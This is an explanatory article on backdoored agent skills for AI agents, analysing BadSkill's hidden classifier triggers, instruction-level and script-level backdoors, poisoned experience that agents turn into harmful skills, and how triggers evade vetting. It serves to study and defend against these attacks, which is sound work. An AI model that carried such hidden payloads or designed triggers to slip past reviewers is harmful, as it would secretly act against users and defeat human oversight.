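# Backdoors in third-party skills for AI agents: hidden triggers in bundled models and the limits of vetting

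## What an agent skill contains and how it runs

An agent skill is an installable package that extends what an AI agent can do. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user and is connected to tools, files or a network. A skill contains written instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms, and often scripts for the agent to run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and people have since published hundreds of thousands of skills.

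Some skills also contain a trained model. Whoever trains that model can put a backdoor in it, which is hidden behavior that runs only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. In *BadSkill*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) built skills with such backdoors in a simulated agent system and measured how reliably the hidden behavior ran.

### The files in a skill

Under the published standard, Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a header, called the frontmatter, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the header in Markdown, with no restrictions on their form.

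Alongside SKILL.md, an author may add directories for scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates, images and lookup tables. These directories are only conventions, and a skill may contain any other files. The standard has no separate category for trained models, so an author can include model weights like any other file.

The header may also include a field called allowed-tools, which lists tools the agent may use without asking the user. Pandey, Singh and colleagues point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) that in at least one major agent, tools missing from the list remain available too, so the field does not restrict which tools that agent can use. Some software ignores the field altogether. Li, Wu and colleagues note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies it, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents does not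 read it.

### One request, from description to script

The developer documentation in Anthropic's *Agent Skills* uses a PDF skill to show what happens during a single request. When a session starts, the agent software searches the skill directories and copies each skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The model receives nothing else from the skill at this stage. The name and description take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word).

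The user then asks the agent to extract the text from a PDF and summarize it. The model compares the request with the descriptions in its prompt and picks the PDF skill. In most products, the model itself makes this choice, without keyword matching, according to the guide that Agent Skills publishes for makers of agent software. A user can usually also call a skill by name. Because the skill's author wrote the description, the author has considerable influence over when the agent selects the skill.

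After picking the skill, the agent runs a command that reads SKILL.md. The instructions enter the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, only at this point. They mention a second file about filling in forms, which the agent doesn't read because this request involves no form. The standard's term for this staged loading is progressive disclosure. It is meant to save space in the context window, so that a user can install dozens of skills and the agent loads the instructions only for the ones a task needs.

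Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill that includes a Python script for listing a form's fields. The agent runs the script from the command line. Unlike the skill's instructions, the script's code doesn't have to enter the context window, and neither does the PDF. The model receives the output without any information about how the script produced it. The same is true of anything the script calls, including another model.

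The script runs with the session's privileges. Pandey and colleagues describe installing a skill as copying a directory to the place where the agent looks for skills. Once installed, the skill can use the shell, files, network access and credentials that the agent already has, but it adds no new privileges.

How much a skill can access depends on the product that runs it. Through Anthropic's API, skills run in a sandboxed container without network access and cannot install more software. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Li and colleagues add that Claude Code now has optional modes that isolate files and network, and they conclude that claims about how well a skill is confined apply to a particular deployment, not to the skill format. That seems right, and it means the same package can be nearly harmless in one deployment and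 dangerous in another.

A tool is a single operation that an agent calls with defined inputs. A skill is a set of instructions that can direct the agent to many tools. Its scripts run wherever the agent works, whereas the ChatGPT Plugins that OpenAI closed in 2024 ran on their providers' servers. The terms overlap in current products. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that in Claude Code, a plugin is a bundle that can contain skills, and a skill directory with one extra file can itself load as a plugin.

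### Who publishes skills, and how many there are

Anthropic supplies ready-made skills for PowerPoint, Excel, Word and PDF files, and organizations write skills for their own procedures. Most publicly available skills come from other sources. Anthropic released the format as an open standard in December 2025, and several dozen agent products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, so an author can write one skill for users of many agents. The author can put the skill in a public code repository and have a marketplace list it. Marketplaces differ in what they check before listing a skill.

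Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from 20,556 public repositories. Nearly half of the repositories (47.0%) held one skill, and the largest held 17,284. At least 14.4% of the skills had explicit signs of being AI-generated, and the true share is probably higher because many generated files have no such signs.

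The 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues examined on two marketplaces came from 2,392 publishers, at least half of whom had only one listing in the sample. The sample leaves out the most popular skills and those that nobody uses, and a publisher with one listing in it may have others outside it. Even so, a person choosing a moderately popular skill will often find little else by the same publisher to judge it by.

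The number of skills grew quickly, though the published counts need careful reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, found 15,082 skills on the marketplace skillsmp.com in December 2025, about two months after the format appeared. Pandey and colleagues cite counts by other researchers of 73,193 skills on the same marketplace a month later and 238,180 unique skills across three distribution platforms and GitHub by March 2026.

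Based on the first two figures, which are the easiest to compare, the marketplace appears to have grown almost fivefold in a month. Some of that increase may be due to how the skills were counted. Liu and colleagues listed the marketplace's skills by running alphabetical searches, and a more thorough crawl would find more even if nobody had published any between the two counts.

The March figure is less than six times the 42,447 skills that Liu and colleagues counted across two marketplaces in December, 15,082 in the first and 27,365 in skills.rest. Comparing it with the first marketplace alone gives a sixteenfold rise in about three months, but that is misleading because the March figure has a much broader scope. Even the comparison with the combined total is rough, since the December total still contained duplicates and the March count did not. The supply clearly grew several times over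 during the winter, but a precise growth rate would need the same crawl repeated over the same sites.

### Skills that carry a model

A model-bearing skill includes or relies on its own trained model. A single request then uses two models. The large language model runs the agent and reads SKILL.md, and one of the skill's scripts calls the second model, which is usually much smaller. Tie and colleagues state that some skills bundle models in this way, but they don't say how many.

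A developer might bundle a small model with a skill, even though the agent already has a capable language model, partly for the reason Anthropic gives for bundling ordinary code. A language model can sort a list by generating the sorted version token by token, but a sorting algorithm takes far less computation and gives the same result every time. A small classifier, which is a model that assigns each input to one of a few categories, offers a similar saving on judgments too fuzzy to write down as a rule. For example, an agent could pick out the complaints from 10,000 customer messages by reading every message, which means paying for every token. A script could instead run the messages through a classifier on the same machine and return only the list of complaints.

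A skill may also bundle a model because its sandbox has no network access. Its scripts then cannot call a model hosted elsewhere, so any model they need that is not already installed has to come in the package.

The "small" models that Tie and colleagues put into their skills have between 494 million and 7.1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up about a gigabyte, far more than a page of instructions and a few scripts.

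In their skills, a parser first turns the user's request into a structured invocation, which is a list of named settings and values. The model receives this list instead of the sentence the user typed. Ordinary scripts get their settings in much the same way, for instance as an input file and an output folder named on the command line.

### A toy classifier

An example with three numbers can show how such a model works. Suppose a PDF skill needs to tell scanned pages, which require slow text recognition, from pages whose text a script can copy directly. The developer gathers some pages and marks each one by hand with a 1 if it needs text recognition or a 0 if it does not. This mark is the page's label, and a page together with its label is a training example.

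The toy classifier uses two facts about a page. Let *x*₁ be 1 if an image fills the page and 0 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the page contains text that a user could select with a mouse. The classifier combines them into one score:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are the weights (*b* is strictly a "bias", but people usually count it among the weights). The score *z*, called the logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of zero gives a probability of one half.

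The loss measures how far the probability lies from the label. For a page with label 1 the loss is −ln *p*, and for a page with label 0 it is −ln(1 − *p*), so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-way classification and the one from which Tie and colleagues start. Training consists of computing the average loss over all the examples, shifting each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeating. If training ended with *w*₁ = 3, *w*₂ = −4 and *b* = −1, the results would look like this:

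| Page | Label | Logit | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-page image, no selectable text | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Selectable text over a background image | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Selectable text only | 0 | −5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scan with a page number stamped on it by software | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The classifier gets the last page badly wrong, with a loss about seventeen times that of the plain scan. More training cannot fix this, because the stamped scan and the page with a background image have the same values of *x*₁ and *x*₂. Any choice of weights therefore gives them the same score, although their labels differ. A larger model with access to the whole page could learn to separate the two if the training set contained enough examples of each.

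To turn these probabilities into decisions, the developer picks a decision threshold, and the script runs text recognition on every page whose probability reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, the script would skip the stamped scan and lose its text. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch that page, but the script would also run text recognition unnecessarily on the page with the background image. The threshold is separate from the weights, so a developer can change it without retraining the model.

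Tie and colleagues built their classifiers from language models that other organizations had already trained. They replaced the final part of each network, which predicts the next token, with one that produces two logits, one for each category. The difference between the two logits corresponds to *z* in the toy example, and the labels, loss and threshold work the same way. The toy classifier has only three weights, so anyone who looks at them can see that selectable text counts against text recognition. No reviewer can read a rule like that from 494 million weights, and a developer can ship the weights without the examples or labels used to train them.

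## What makes a skill backdoored

A backdoored skill contains behavior that its description and instructions do not disclose and that its users would not have agreed to. This behavior runs only when a request meets a condition that an attacker chose in advance, called the trigger. On every other request, the skill works as advertised.

Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, give a formal version. Let *c*(*q*) be 1 if the request *q* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Let *a* be the payload, which is the hidden action. They compare the backdoored skill with a clean version of the same skill:

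- If *c*(*q*) = 0, the backdoored skill does what the clean one does.
- If *c*(*q*) = 1, it does what the clean one does and also performs *a*.

Under their definition, a triggered request still gets its proper result, so the user has no reason to look for a problem. The three conditions above are looser because they also allow the payload to replace the normal work.

Real skills only approximate either definition, and researchers measure how closely. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered requests on which the payload runs. Tie and colleagues pair it with benign accuracy (BA), the share of untriggered requests that the skill sends to its normal branch. A BA of 98% means that the payload misfired, or ran without the trigger, on the other 2%. Despite its name, BA does not measure the quality of the work, so a summarizer that wrote useless summaries would have a BA of 100%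 if its payload never ran on untriggered requests.

### Skills that meet only part of the definition

A backdoored skill has a trigger that is present in some of its ordinary uses and absent in others. A skill that tells the agent to run a harmful script every time has no such trigger, so it is malicious but not backdoored, even if the script is well disguised. If using the skill counted as the trigger, every malicious program would have a backdoor.

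*ElasticBack* (Sui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the paper's own attack, which uses skills with a trigger, against always-on skills. Averaged over three kinds of payload and four language models, the always-on payload ran on 81% of ordinary requests and practically the same share of requests meant to trigger it. In the skills with a trigger, the payload ran on 89% of triggered requests and 6% of ordinary ones. Vetting skills by trying a few ordinary requests would therefore expose most of the always-on ones, but when Sui and colleagues vetted their triggered skills this way on one of the four models, they caught at most 2% of them.

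A careless skill can be just as dangerous. For example, a script that converts files might paste each file name, unchecked, into a system command. Someone who sends the user a file with a carefully chosen name could then make the script run a command of their own. This flaw is a vulnerability rather than a backdoor, because the attacker found it after the skill was written and nobody chose the triggering condition in advance. The same code would be a backdoor if the author had left the flaw in on purpose to use later, and a reviewer who had only the files could not tell which it was. Sui and colleagues cite an audit that found severe security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 community skills. A severe issue may be a mistake, so this figure does not measure how many skills have backdoors.

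A skill can also tell the agent to fetch instructions or code from a web address each time it runs. The author can keep harmless content at that address until a marketplace approves the skill, then replace it with something harmful, so the package contains nothing harmful during review. If the server sends the harmful content to every user, the skill has become always malicious. If it sends that content only in response to certain requests, the skill and its server together meet all three conditions, although the trigger and the payload are both outside the package. Cutting off network access would stop this attack but not the trigger in a BadSkill package, which already contains everything the trigger needs.

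In the last case, no attacker writes or publishes the skill. Some agents make their own skills by condensing records of earlier tasks into reusable instructions. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful records in the material from which two such systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, extract skills. It used 65 records that presented the harmful action as routine work, 65 with openly malicious wording, and 20 clean ones.

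A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX extracted from them. Deleting the records did not remove the skills. In a test with 25 tasks, the agent selected a harmful skill for 10 tasks before the researchers deleted the records and for 8 afterward.

Ying and colleagues call these skills backdoors. The skills have hidden behavior but no attacker-chosen trigger. When a harmful skill comes up depends on the agent's router, which picks skills that seem to fit a task and which the attacker does not control. With SkillX, the router picked a harmful skill for 56.2% of the tasks the researchers designed to bring one up, and for 20.0% of unrelated clean tasks. With Anything2Skill, the rates were 89.2% and 95.0%, though the 95.0% counts only whether the agent retrieved a harmful skill. An attack that reaches clean tasks that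 often is closer to the always-malicious skill than to a backdoor.

The rates are also hard to apply to real agents. In the SkillX library, 305 of the 356 skills came from poisoned records, as did all 30 in the Anything2Skill collection, so the agent had few or no clean skills to choose from. The researchers counted a success when a pattern matcher or the judge flagged the selected skill as harmful, but they did not run the skills against live services. The same language model extracted, selected and judged the skills.

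In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) later tried the same attack on two other extraction systems. The complete harmful behavior ended up in a skill in 3 of 9 attempts on one system and in none of 9 on the other. The samples are small, and Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, but the outcome clearly depends a great deal on the extraction system. In their own attack, every record shows a task done correctly. The extracted skill turns a practice that was right for those tasks into a general rule, which does damage where it doesn't apply. This skill has no trigger either, and it would be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

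Poisoned experience can still produce a full backdoor. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could submit requests to an agent that learns from its tasks, but could not see or edit the agent's skills. With the researchers' default model, the learned skills completed the task correctly and also carried out the hidden action on 46% of triggered tasks in one system and 51% in another. With GPT-5.5, the figure was about 70% in both. With the default model, accuracy on untriggered tasks was three to five points lower than for skills learned only from clean tasks. These skills count as backdoored, even though the agent wrote them itself, because they have hidden behavior, a chosen trigger and largely normal function.

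### Where the condition can sit

Some part of the skill or the agent has to check whether a request meets the trigger. In BadSkill, a bundled model does this, and the condition is in its weights. *SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, ICML 2026) puts the condition mainly in the skill's scripts. Its ASR ranged from 26.7% to 97.2% across the nine language models used to run the agent. Sui and colleagues put the condition in the instruction text of SKILL.md. Their attack had the average ASR of 89% given above and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by three points.

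The location of the trigger condition affects how much the attack depends on the agent's own language model. If the condition is in the skill's instructions, that model has to read it, judge whether the request meets it, and follow the instructions attached to it. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ElasticBack had an attack success rate of 72 to 76% and misfired on 20 to 24% of ordinary requests, compared with at most 2% on each of the other three models. SkillTrojan also depends on the agent's model, which must complete a chain of script calls for the attack to work. In BadSkill, the agent's model only has to choose the skill, and the bundled classifier then checks for the trigger and activates the attack.

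The papers' figures for ordinary requests are not comparable because they measure different things. In the SkillTrojan run with the highest ASR, clean accuracy was 89.3%, which is the share of questions about a medical database that the agent answered correctly. A wrong answer would not lower BA in BadSkill.

### The attacker and the path of a request in BadSkill

In Tie and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a skill author who does everything before publication. The attacker designs the skill's settings and the parser that reads them, trains the classifier, and publishes the package through the normal channel. They know how people generally use skills of that kind, but not the victim's private prompts, conversation history or configuration. They cannot change the agent software, the language model that runs the agent, or the machine's privileges.

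Take the study's summarizing skill. A user asks for a summary of a meeting report with the length set to "short" and the verbosity set to "zero". The agent's language model chooses the skill, and the agent software loads it. The skill's parser then turns the request into a structured invocation with three entries, for the text, the length and the verbosity. The skill writes these out in a standard form and gives them to the classifier, which returns a score *p* between 0 and 1. The skill compares the score with a threshold *τ* (tau):

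- If *p* < *τ*, it runs the normal branch.
- If *p* ≥ *τ*, it runs the payload branch.

The score for this request should be low, so the user gets a summary. The trigger chosen for this skill is the length "micro" combined with the verbosity "zero". If the user had asked for both, the score should have reached the threshold and the payload branch would have run.

Under the threat model, the attacker cannot send the request that triggers the backdoor. A user has to ask for the right combination, either by chance or because the skill's author has made it an attractive option. The attack success rate (ASR) does not measure how often this happens, because it counts only requests that already contain the trigger. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, an ASR of 99% would mean that the payload ran about once per 10,000 requests. Tie and colleagues do not estimate how often real users would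 choose the combinations that serve as triggers.

### The experiment

The study used 13 skills in a simulated environment modeled on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Eight had triggers, including the summarizer, a unit converter and an email drafter. The other five, including a translator and a list sorter, had none and served as controls. The harmless payload wrote a timestamped marker file.

Tie and colleagues trained classifiers from eight open language models, using the same loss settings for each. They tested the classifiers on 396 triggered and 571 untriggered requests. Of the triggered requests, 48 used phrasings that had not occurred in training. The untriggered requests included 385 to the eight skills with triggers and 186 to the controls. Only 16 untriggered requests were hard negatives (requests that almost match a trigger but must count as ordinary) that the researchers had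 set aside for the test.

| Model from which the classifier was built | Average ASR over eight skills |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 98.5% |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 99.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 97.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 98.7% |

Model size made no visible difference, and the smallest Qwen model did as well as the largest. The best and worst results differ by two percentage points, or roughly eight requests out of 396, which is too little to rank the models.

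These rates measure only how well a classifier sorts requests into two groups. Even a small language model can easily recognize two or three fixed settings in a tidy list, so the high ASR is not very surprising. An ordinary line of code could do the same without errors, provided the parser had read the request correctly, but using a model lets the attacker hide the rule.

Because the payload is a marker file, the numbers measure only how often the skill triggered it, not how often a harmful payload would have succeeded in a real deployment.

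### What the weights hide

Tie and colleagues describe the malicious logic as hidden in the bundled model and conclude that ordinary code inspection reveals little of it. That is true of the trigger, since a reviewer would find nothing in the summarizer's weights that points to the word "micro".

The trigger can be hidden in the model, but in the study's design the payload has to be in the skill's code, where a reviewer can read it. The classifier only produces a score, and the study's main model is stored in the safetensors format, which holds arrays of numbers and a short header but no program that could run. The skill's code therefore has to compare the score with the threshold, branch on the result and carry out the action. A reviewer of the experimental summarizer would find a script that gets a score from a model and, if the score is high enough, writes a file unrelated to summaries.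 They could object to that without knowing which requests lead to it.

The classifier itself should also raise questions. In the experiment, it only recognizes the trigger and contributes nothing to the summary or the converted measurement. The smallest model's file takes up 1.9 gigabytes, at about four bytes per parameter. Converting furlongs to meters takes one multiplication, so a reviewer might ask why a unit converter needs such a large file. A reviewer who read the script would find that the conversion never uses the model's answer. A tester could also set the threshold to zero, so that every request reaches the payload branch, and watch the payload run without ever finding the trigger.

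An attacker still gains something by hiding the trigger. Many honest skills, like the page-sorting example in the previous section, contain a classifier and a branch, so that structure alone doesn't show that a skill is backdoored. Some payloads are also ambiguous. For example, a user may want a script to upload a diagnostic report after a crash. If the code ran that upload only for one odd combination of length and verbosity, a reviewer would immediately see that something was wrong. But when the code compares a model's score with a threshold, the reviewer has to trust the skill author's account of what the score means.

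Reviewers can also miss a trigger condition that is written in plain text. In Sui and colleagues' experiments, the condition was in SKILL.md, and a language model that audited that file caught between 22% and 46% of the poisoned skills, depending on the payload. The payload was in a separate script that the audit did not cover, so a reviewer who read the whole package might do better. Tie and colleagues claim that their attack is less exposed to code inspection. This is a reasonable argument about the trigger, but they did not test their skills against any reviewer or scanner, so they have no detection rate to support it.

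The objection also depends on the bundled model being a classifier. If a skill's model wrote the summary, a backdoor could change the text directly, and the code would need no separate payload branch for a reviewer to find. Earlier research has shown that language models can learn this kind of hidden behavior, but BadSkill did not test it inside a skill.

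## Triggers made of several ordinary settings

The summarizer's payload runs when a request sets the length to "micro" and the verbosity to "zero". Tie and colleagues call a trigger of this kind compositional, because it requires several settings to hold at once, each of them ordinary by itself. They define it as a list of *m* settings *a*₁ to *a*ₘ with the values *v*₁ to *v*ₘ that they must have. For a structured invocation *x*, the rule is a product:

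Γ(*x*) = 1[*a*₁ = *v*₁] × 1[*a*₂ = *v*₂] × … × 1[*a*ₘ = *v*ₘ]

Each factor is an indicator function, equal to 1 if the setting has the required value in *x* and 0 otherwise. One wrong setting makes the product 0, so Γ(*x*) = 1 only for a request that meets every condition. Six of the eight triggers in BadSkill have two settings, and the other two have three.

Γ is the rule the attacker intends. The classifier learns an approximation of it from labeled examples, so its decisions can differ from Γ.

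### From rare words to combinations

Early backdoors in text models used a single rare word as the trigger. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used letter groups such as "cf" and "mn". Inserting "cf" into a scathing film review made the backdoored classifier rate it positive with almost 100% confidence. A rare word is unlikely to set off the backdoor on unrelated text, as a common word such as "the" would, so the backdoor is harder to detect. But a rare word looks odd to anyone who reads the input.

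*BadNL* (2020) states that a trigger should overlap as little as possible with clean data and should not consist of infrequent words. A combination of common words can meet both requirements, which a single word can hardly do.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) already used combinations as triggers. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) split the trigger across the prompt, with one word in the instruction and another in the text it applied to. At first, the models also ran the payload when both words were in the same part of the prompt, so the researchers had to add counterexamples. Structured settings mostly avoid this problem because the parser attaches each value to a name. For example, the word "zero" in a meeting report doesn't count as a verbosity of "zero".

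### The note-cleanup trigger

One of the BadSkill packages rewrites messy notes as short bullet points. Its parser extracts the notes, a style preset and a heading mode. The trigger is the preset "compact-v3" together with the heading mode "keep-short". A user who asks for "minimal" with "keep-short" should get only the tidied notes.

A classifier with two inputs can show what training has to achieve. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the preset is "compact-v3", let *x*₂ be 1 if the heading mode is "keep-short", and compute the logit *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* as in the page-sorting example. A positive logit sends the request to the payload. The table compares two possible sets of weights. With the first (*w*₁ = 4, *w*₂ = 4, *b* = −6), the logit is positive only when both settings are present. With the second (*w*₁ = 6, *w*₂ = 0, *b* = −3), it is positive whenever the preset is "compact-v3", regardless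 of the heading mode.

| Preset | Heading mode | Γ | Logit if both settings count | Logit if only the preset counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | another mode | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| minimal | keep-short | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| compact-v3 | another mode | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| compact-v3 | keep-short | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The preset-only classifier misclassifies the request that combines "compact-v3" with another heading mode and classifies the other three correctly. If the training set contains no example of that request, nothing in training penalizes the shortcut. The shortcut even has a lower loss on the two "keep-short" rows, because its logits there are further from zero.

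Larger models take such shortcuts too. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) trained a model to respond to the trigger phrase "tell me seriously". The attack success rate was 99.2% with the full phrase and still 20.9% with the word "seriously" alone.

### What hard negatives teach

Hard negatives are near-matches to the trigger, labeled 0 (ordinary) in training, that are meant to prevent these shortcuts. BadSkill defines them as inputs that meet all but one of the trigger's conditions. The idea is older than BadSkill. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier attack that needed *n* trigger words and whose model was trained on counterexamples with *n* − 1 of them.

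For note cleanup, the hard negatives keep the heading mode at "keep-short" but replace "compact-v3" with "compact-v2", "minimal", "plain" or "brief-grid". Without them, the classifier might learn to trigger the payload on any request for compact notes. Because "compact-v2" is labeled 0 and "compact-v3" is labeled 1, it has to learn to distinguish the version numbers. Tie and colleagues wrote 52 hard-negative templates for the eight skills and mixed altered copies of them into the ordinary training examples.

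In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model trained with as many counterexamples of each kind as triggered examples misfired on 3.4% of requests that contained only the instruction's trigger word. With half as many counterexamples, the rate was 35.1%.

The counterexamples also have to cover the right cases. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combined a trigger word with a minimum input length and trained on all four combinations of the two conditions. The model could still rely too much on the word because length was a weaker signal, so the researchers adjusted the sampling to make it learn both.

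The hard negatives that Tie and colleagues describe are less complete. In seven of the eight skills, the examples always change the same setting. The note-cleanup examples change only the preset, so they cover the second row of the table but not the third. The unit converter's examples change either the source or the destination unit, but always keep the number 1729.

The study's formula would allow hard negatives that change any of the settings, and some ordinary training requests may happen to pair "compact-v3" with another heading mode. But the examples the study describes would not stop a classifier from ignoring the heading mode. Tie and colleagues state that neither setting is enough alone, which is true of the rule they defined but less certain of the trained classifier. If the classifier responds to "compact-v3" alone, the trigger is a single setting, and a tester could find it by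 trying each preset once.

The test set can't settle this because it has only 16 hard negatives, three for each of four skills and one for each of the others, including note cleanup. The reported results count them only as part of benign accuracy (BA). Even if a classifier got all 16 right, its true misfire rate on such requests could be as high as about 17%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

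The other test requests probably include more near-misses, because the sample ordinary prompts for all eight skills match all but one of the trigger's settings. For example, the note-cleanup sample asks for "minimal" with "keep-short". These prompts make the test harder than 16 near-misses alone would, but in seven skills they change the same setting as the hard negatives, and the unit converter's sample again keeps 1729.

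### How many settings a trigger needs

Tie and colleagues also compared triggers of different lengths on the three smaller Qwen models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Triggers with two or three settings had an average ASR of at least 95% on all three models. Shorter and longer triggers were less effective. The researchers suggest that the classifier confuses a single setting with similar harmless values, and that a long trigger may be too specific for the classifier to generalize.

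The explanation for single settings is plausible but incomplete. If the model confuses the trigger with harmless values, this should show up first as misfires on ordinary requests, which attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure. The definition of a hard negative is also a problem. A hard negative meets all but one of the trigger's conditions, so when there is only one condition, every ordinary request qualifies.

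Longer triggers can work better than short ones. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) put backdoors in the language models that run agents, with triggers of one to five everyday words from a professional field. Longer triggers worked better in all nine combinations of model and field. The attack success rate (ASR) was 94.3% to 96.6% with one word and 97.9% to 98.8% with five. Misfires fell from about 1% of requests to 0.1%.

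The amount of training data may account for the difference. Zhang and Pei generated 2,500 examples for each trigger, whereas BadSkill's training set had between 25 and 83 triggered examples per skill. A few dozen examples of a four-part rule give a classifier little evidence that all four parts matter. However, the misfire rates come from 5,000 general-purpose requests, few of which would contain even one of the specialist words, so they don't show how often the backdoor would misfire on requests that match most but not all of the trigger.

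Two or three settings therefore seem to be enough for an attacker. The evidence that more would fail is weak, because the comparison covers only one model family in one simulated environment.

### Requests with typing errors

Real requests contain mistakes, so Tie and colleagues altered the test requests and ran them through the smallest Qwen classifier again.

| Change to the request | Average ASR over eight skills | ASR for note cleanup |
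|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Typos, 5% | 88.6% | 81.0% |
| Typos, 10% | 80.7% | 66.7% |
| Word swaps, 10% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Deleted characters, 5% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| Inserted characters, 5% | 94.2% | 92.9% |

They conclude that the classifier has not memorized an exact string and that ordinary variation in wording is unlikely to disable the backdoor. Word swaps had only a small effect, which fits this conclusion, though the parser may be partly responsible because it can recover the same settings from differently ordered text. The classifier was also trained on requests with typos and shuffled words, so the training data already covered some of these changes.

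High ASR on damaged requests also suggests that the classifier is imprecise. The values "compact-v3" and "keep-short" contain 20 characters in total. If the 5% deletion rate applied evenly to every character, both values would survive intact in only about 36% of requests (0.95²⁰), yet the payload ran on 83.3% of the damaged requests. Either the parser repaired many of the damaged values, or the classifier accepted values that only resemble the trigger. A request for "compact-v" does not meet the condition in the formula for Γ, but the study counts a payload run on it as a success.

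With 10% typos, the unit converter's BA fell from 100% to 88.5%, so more than one in ten ordinary requests ran the payload. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in other backdoored language models, where words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful response. Training a classifier to tolerate spelling mistakes makes the trigger less precise, so a tester may be able to set off the payload without finding the exact combination.

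### Three senses of stealth

People who call a trigger stealthy can mean different things:

- **Ordinary values.** Someone who reads a request or a list of the skill's options sees nothing strange.
- **A rare combination.** The values seldom occur together, so someone who tries out the skill is unlikely to set off the payload.
- **An unreadable rule.** Someone who inspects the package cannot work out which combination matters.

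A compositional trigger helps with the first two. The rule is unreadable because the condition is stored in the model's weights, where a single rare word would be just as hard to find.

All eight BadSkill triggers are equally unreadable, since a classifier holds each of them. They differ a good deal in the other two respects. Nobody has measured how often users choose these values, so the judgments in this table are rough:

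| Skill | Trigger | Do the values look ordinary? | Would casual testing miss the combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Length "micro", verbosity "zero" | Yes | Perhaps not, as testers often try extremes |
| Note cleanup | Preset "compact-v3", headings "keep-short" | Yes | Perhaps not, if the options are listed |
| Text formatter | Template "alpha-7", spacing "balanced" | Yes, as an internal template name | Perhaps not, if the templates are listed |
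| JSON transformer | Schema "draft-2019-09-strict", field order "preserve" | Almost, but "-strict" is not part of the standard version name | Probably |
| CSV processor | Delimiter "pipe", quote "tilde", header "keep" | The tilde is an odd quotation mark | Probably |
| Calendar formatter | Time zone "UTC-12", date style "iso-week" | Valid, but no inhabited place uses that time zone | Probably |
| Email drafter | Tone "diplomatic-urgent", priority "omega" | Doubtful, as few people rank email by Greek letters | Probably |
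| Unit converter | 1729, from furlongs to meters | The units do, but the request doesn't | Almost certainly |

The unit converter's combination is the best hidden, but the request that triggers it is the least natural. Furlongs are used mainly in horse racing, where races are rarely longer than about 20 furlongs, so hardly anyone will ask by accident to convert 1729 of them, which is roughly 348 kilometers.

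The summarizer has the opposite strengths. A user who wants a very short summary may well choose both "micro" and "zero", so the combination is probably much more common than if people picked the two settings independently. *Lethe* (2025) notes that requiring every part of a trigger to be present sharply reduces accidental activation, but the reduction is smaller when the parts tend to occur together.

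Invented preset names are a special case because the skill's author chooses them. "compact-v3" looks ordinary because the author surrounded it with similar names. Testers can use the same list of names to decide what to try.

### Who supplies the trigger

In the attacks that Kurita and colleagues studied, the attacker writes the input. A spammer can get past a backdoored filter by putting "cf" in the message, even if nobody else ever types it. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) calls this an explicit trigger, a rare pattern that someone deliberately inserts.

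BadSkill's attacker has no such control, because the victim makes the requests. A triggering combination that ordinary users often choose will probably also come up in testing or early use, where someone may notice the payload. If users almost never choose it, as seems likely for the unit converter's trigger, the skill can pass its tests but will harm very few people.

A rare trigger can still be worthwhile for an attacker who doesn't care which users it reaches, because a popular skill handles far more requests than its testers try. If one request in 10,000 triggers the payload, as imagined earlier, it would run about 100 times in a million requests, but a tester who tried 50 would probably never see it. A rare trigger is less useful against a particular person, and each run gives someone a chance to detect the attack.

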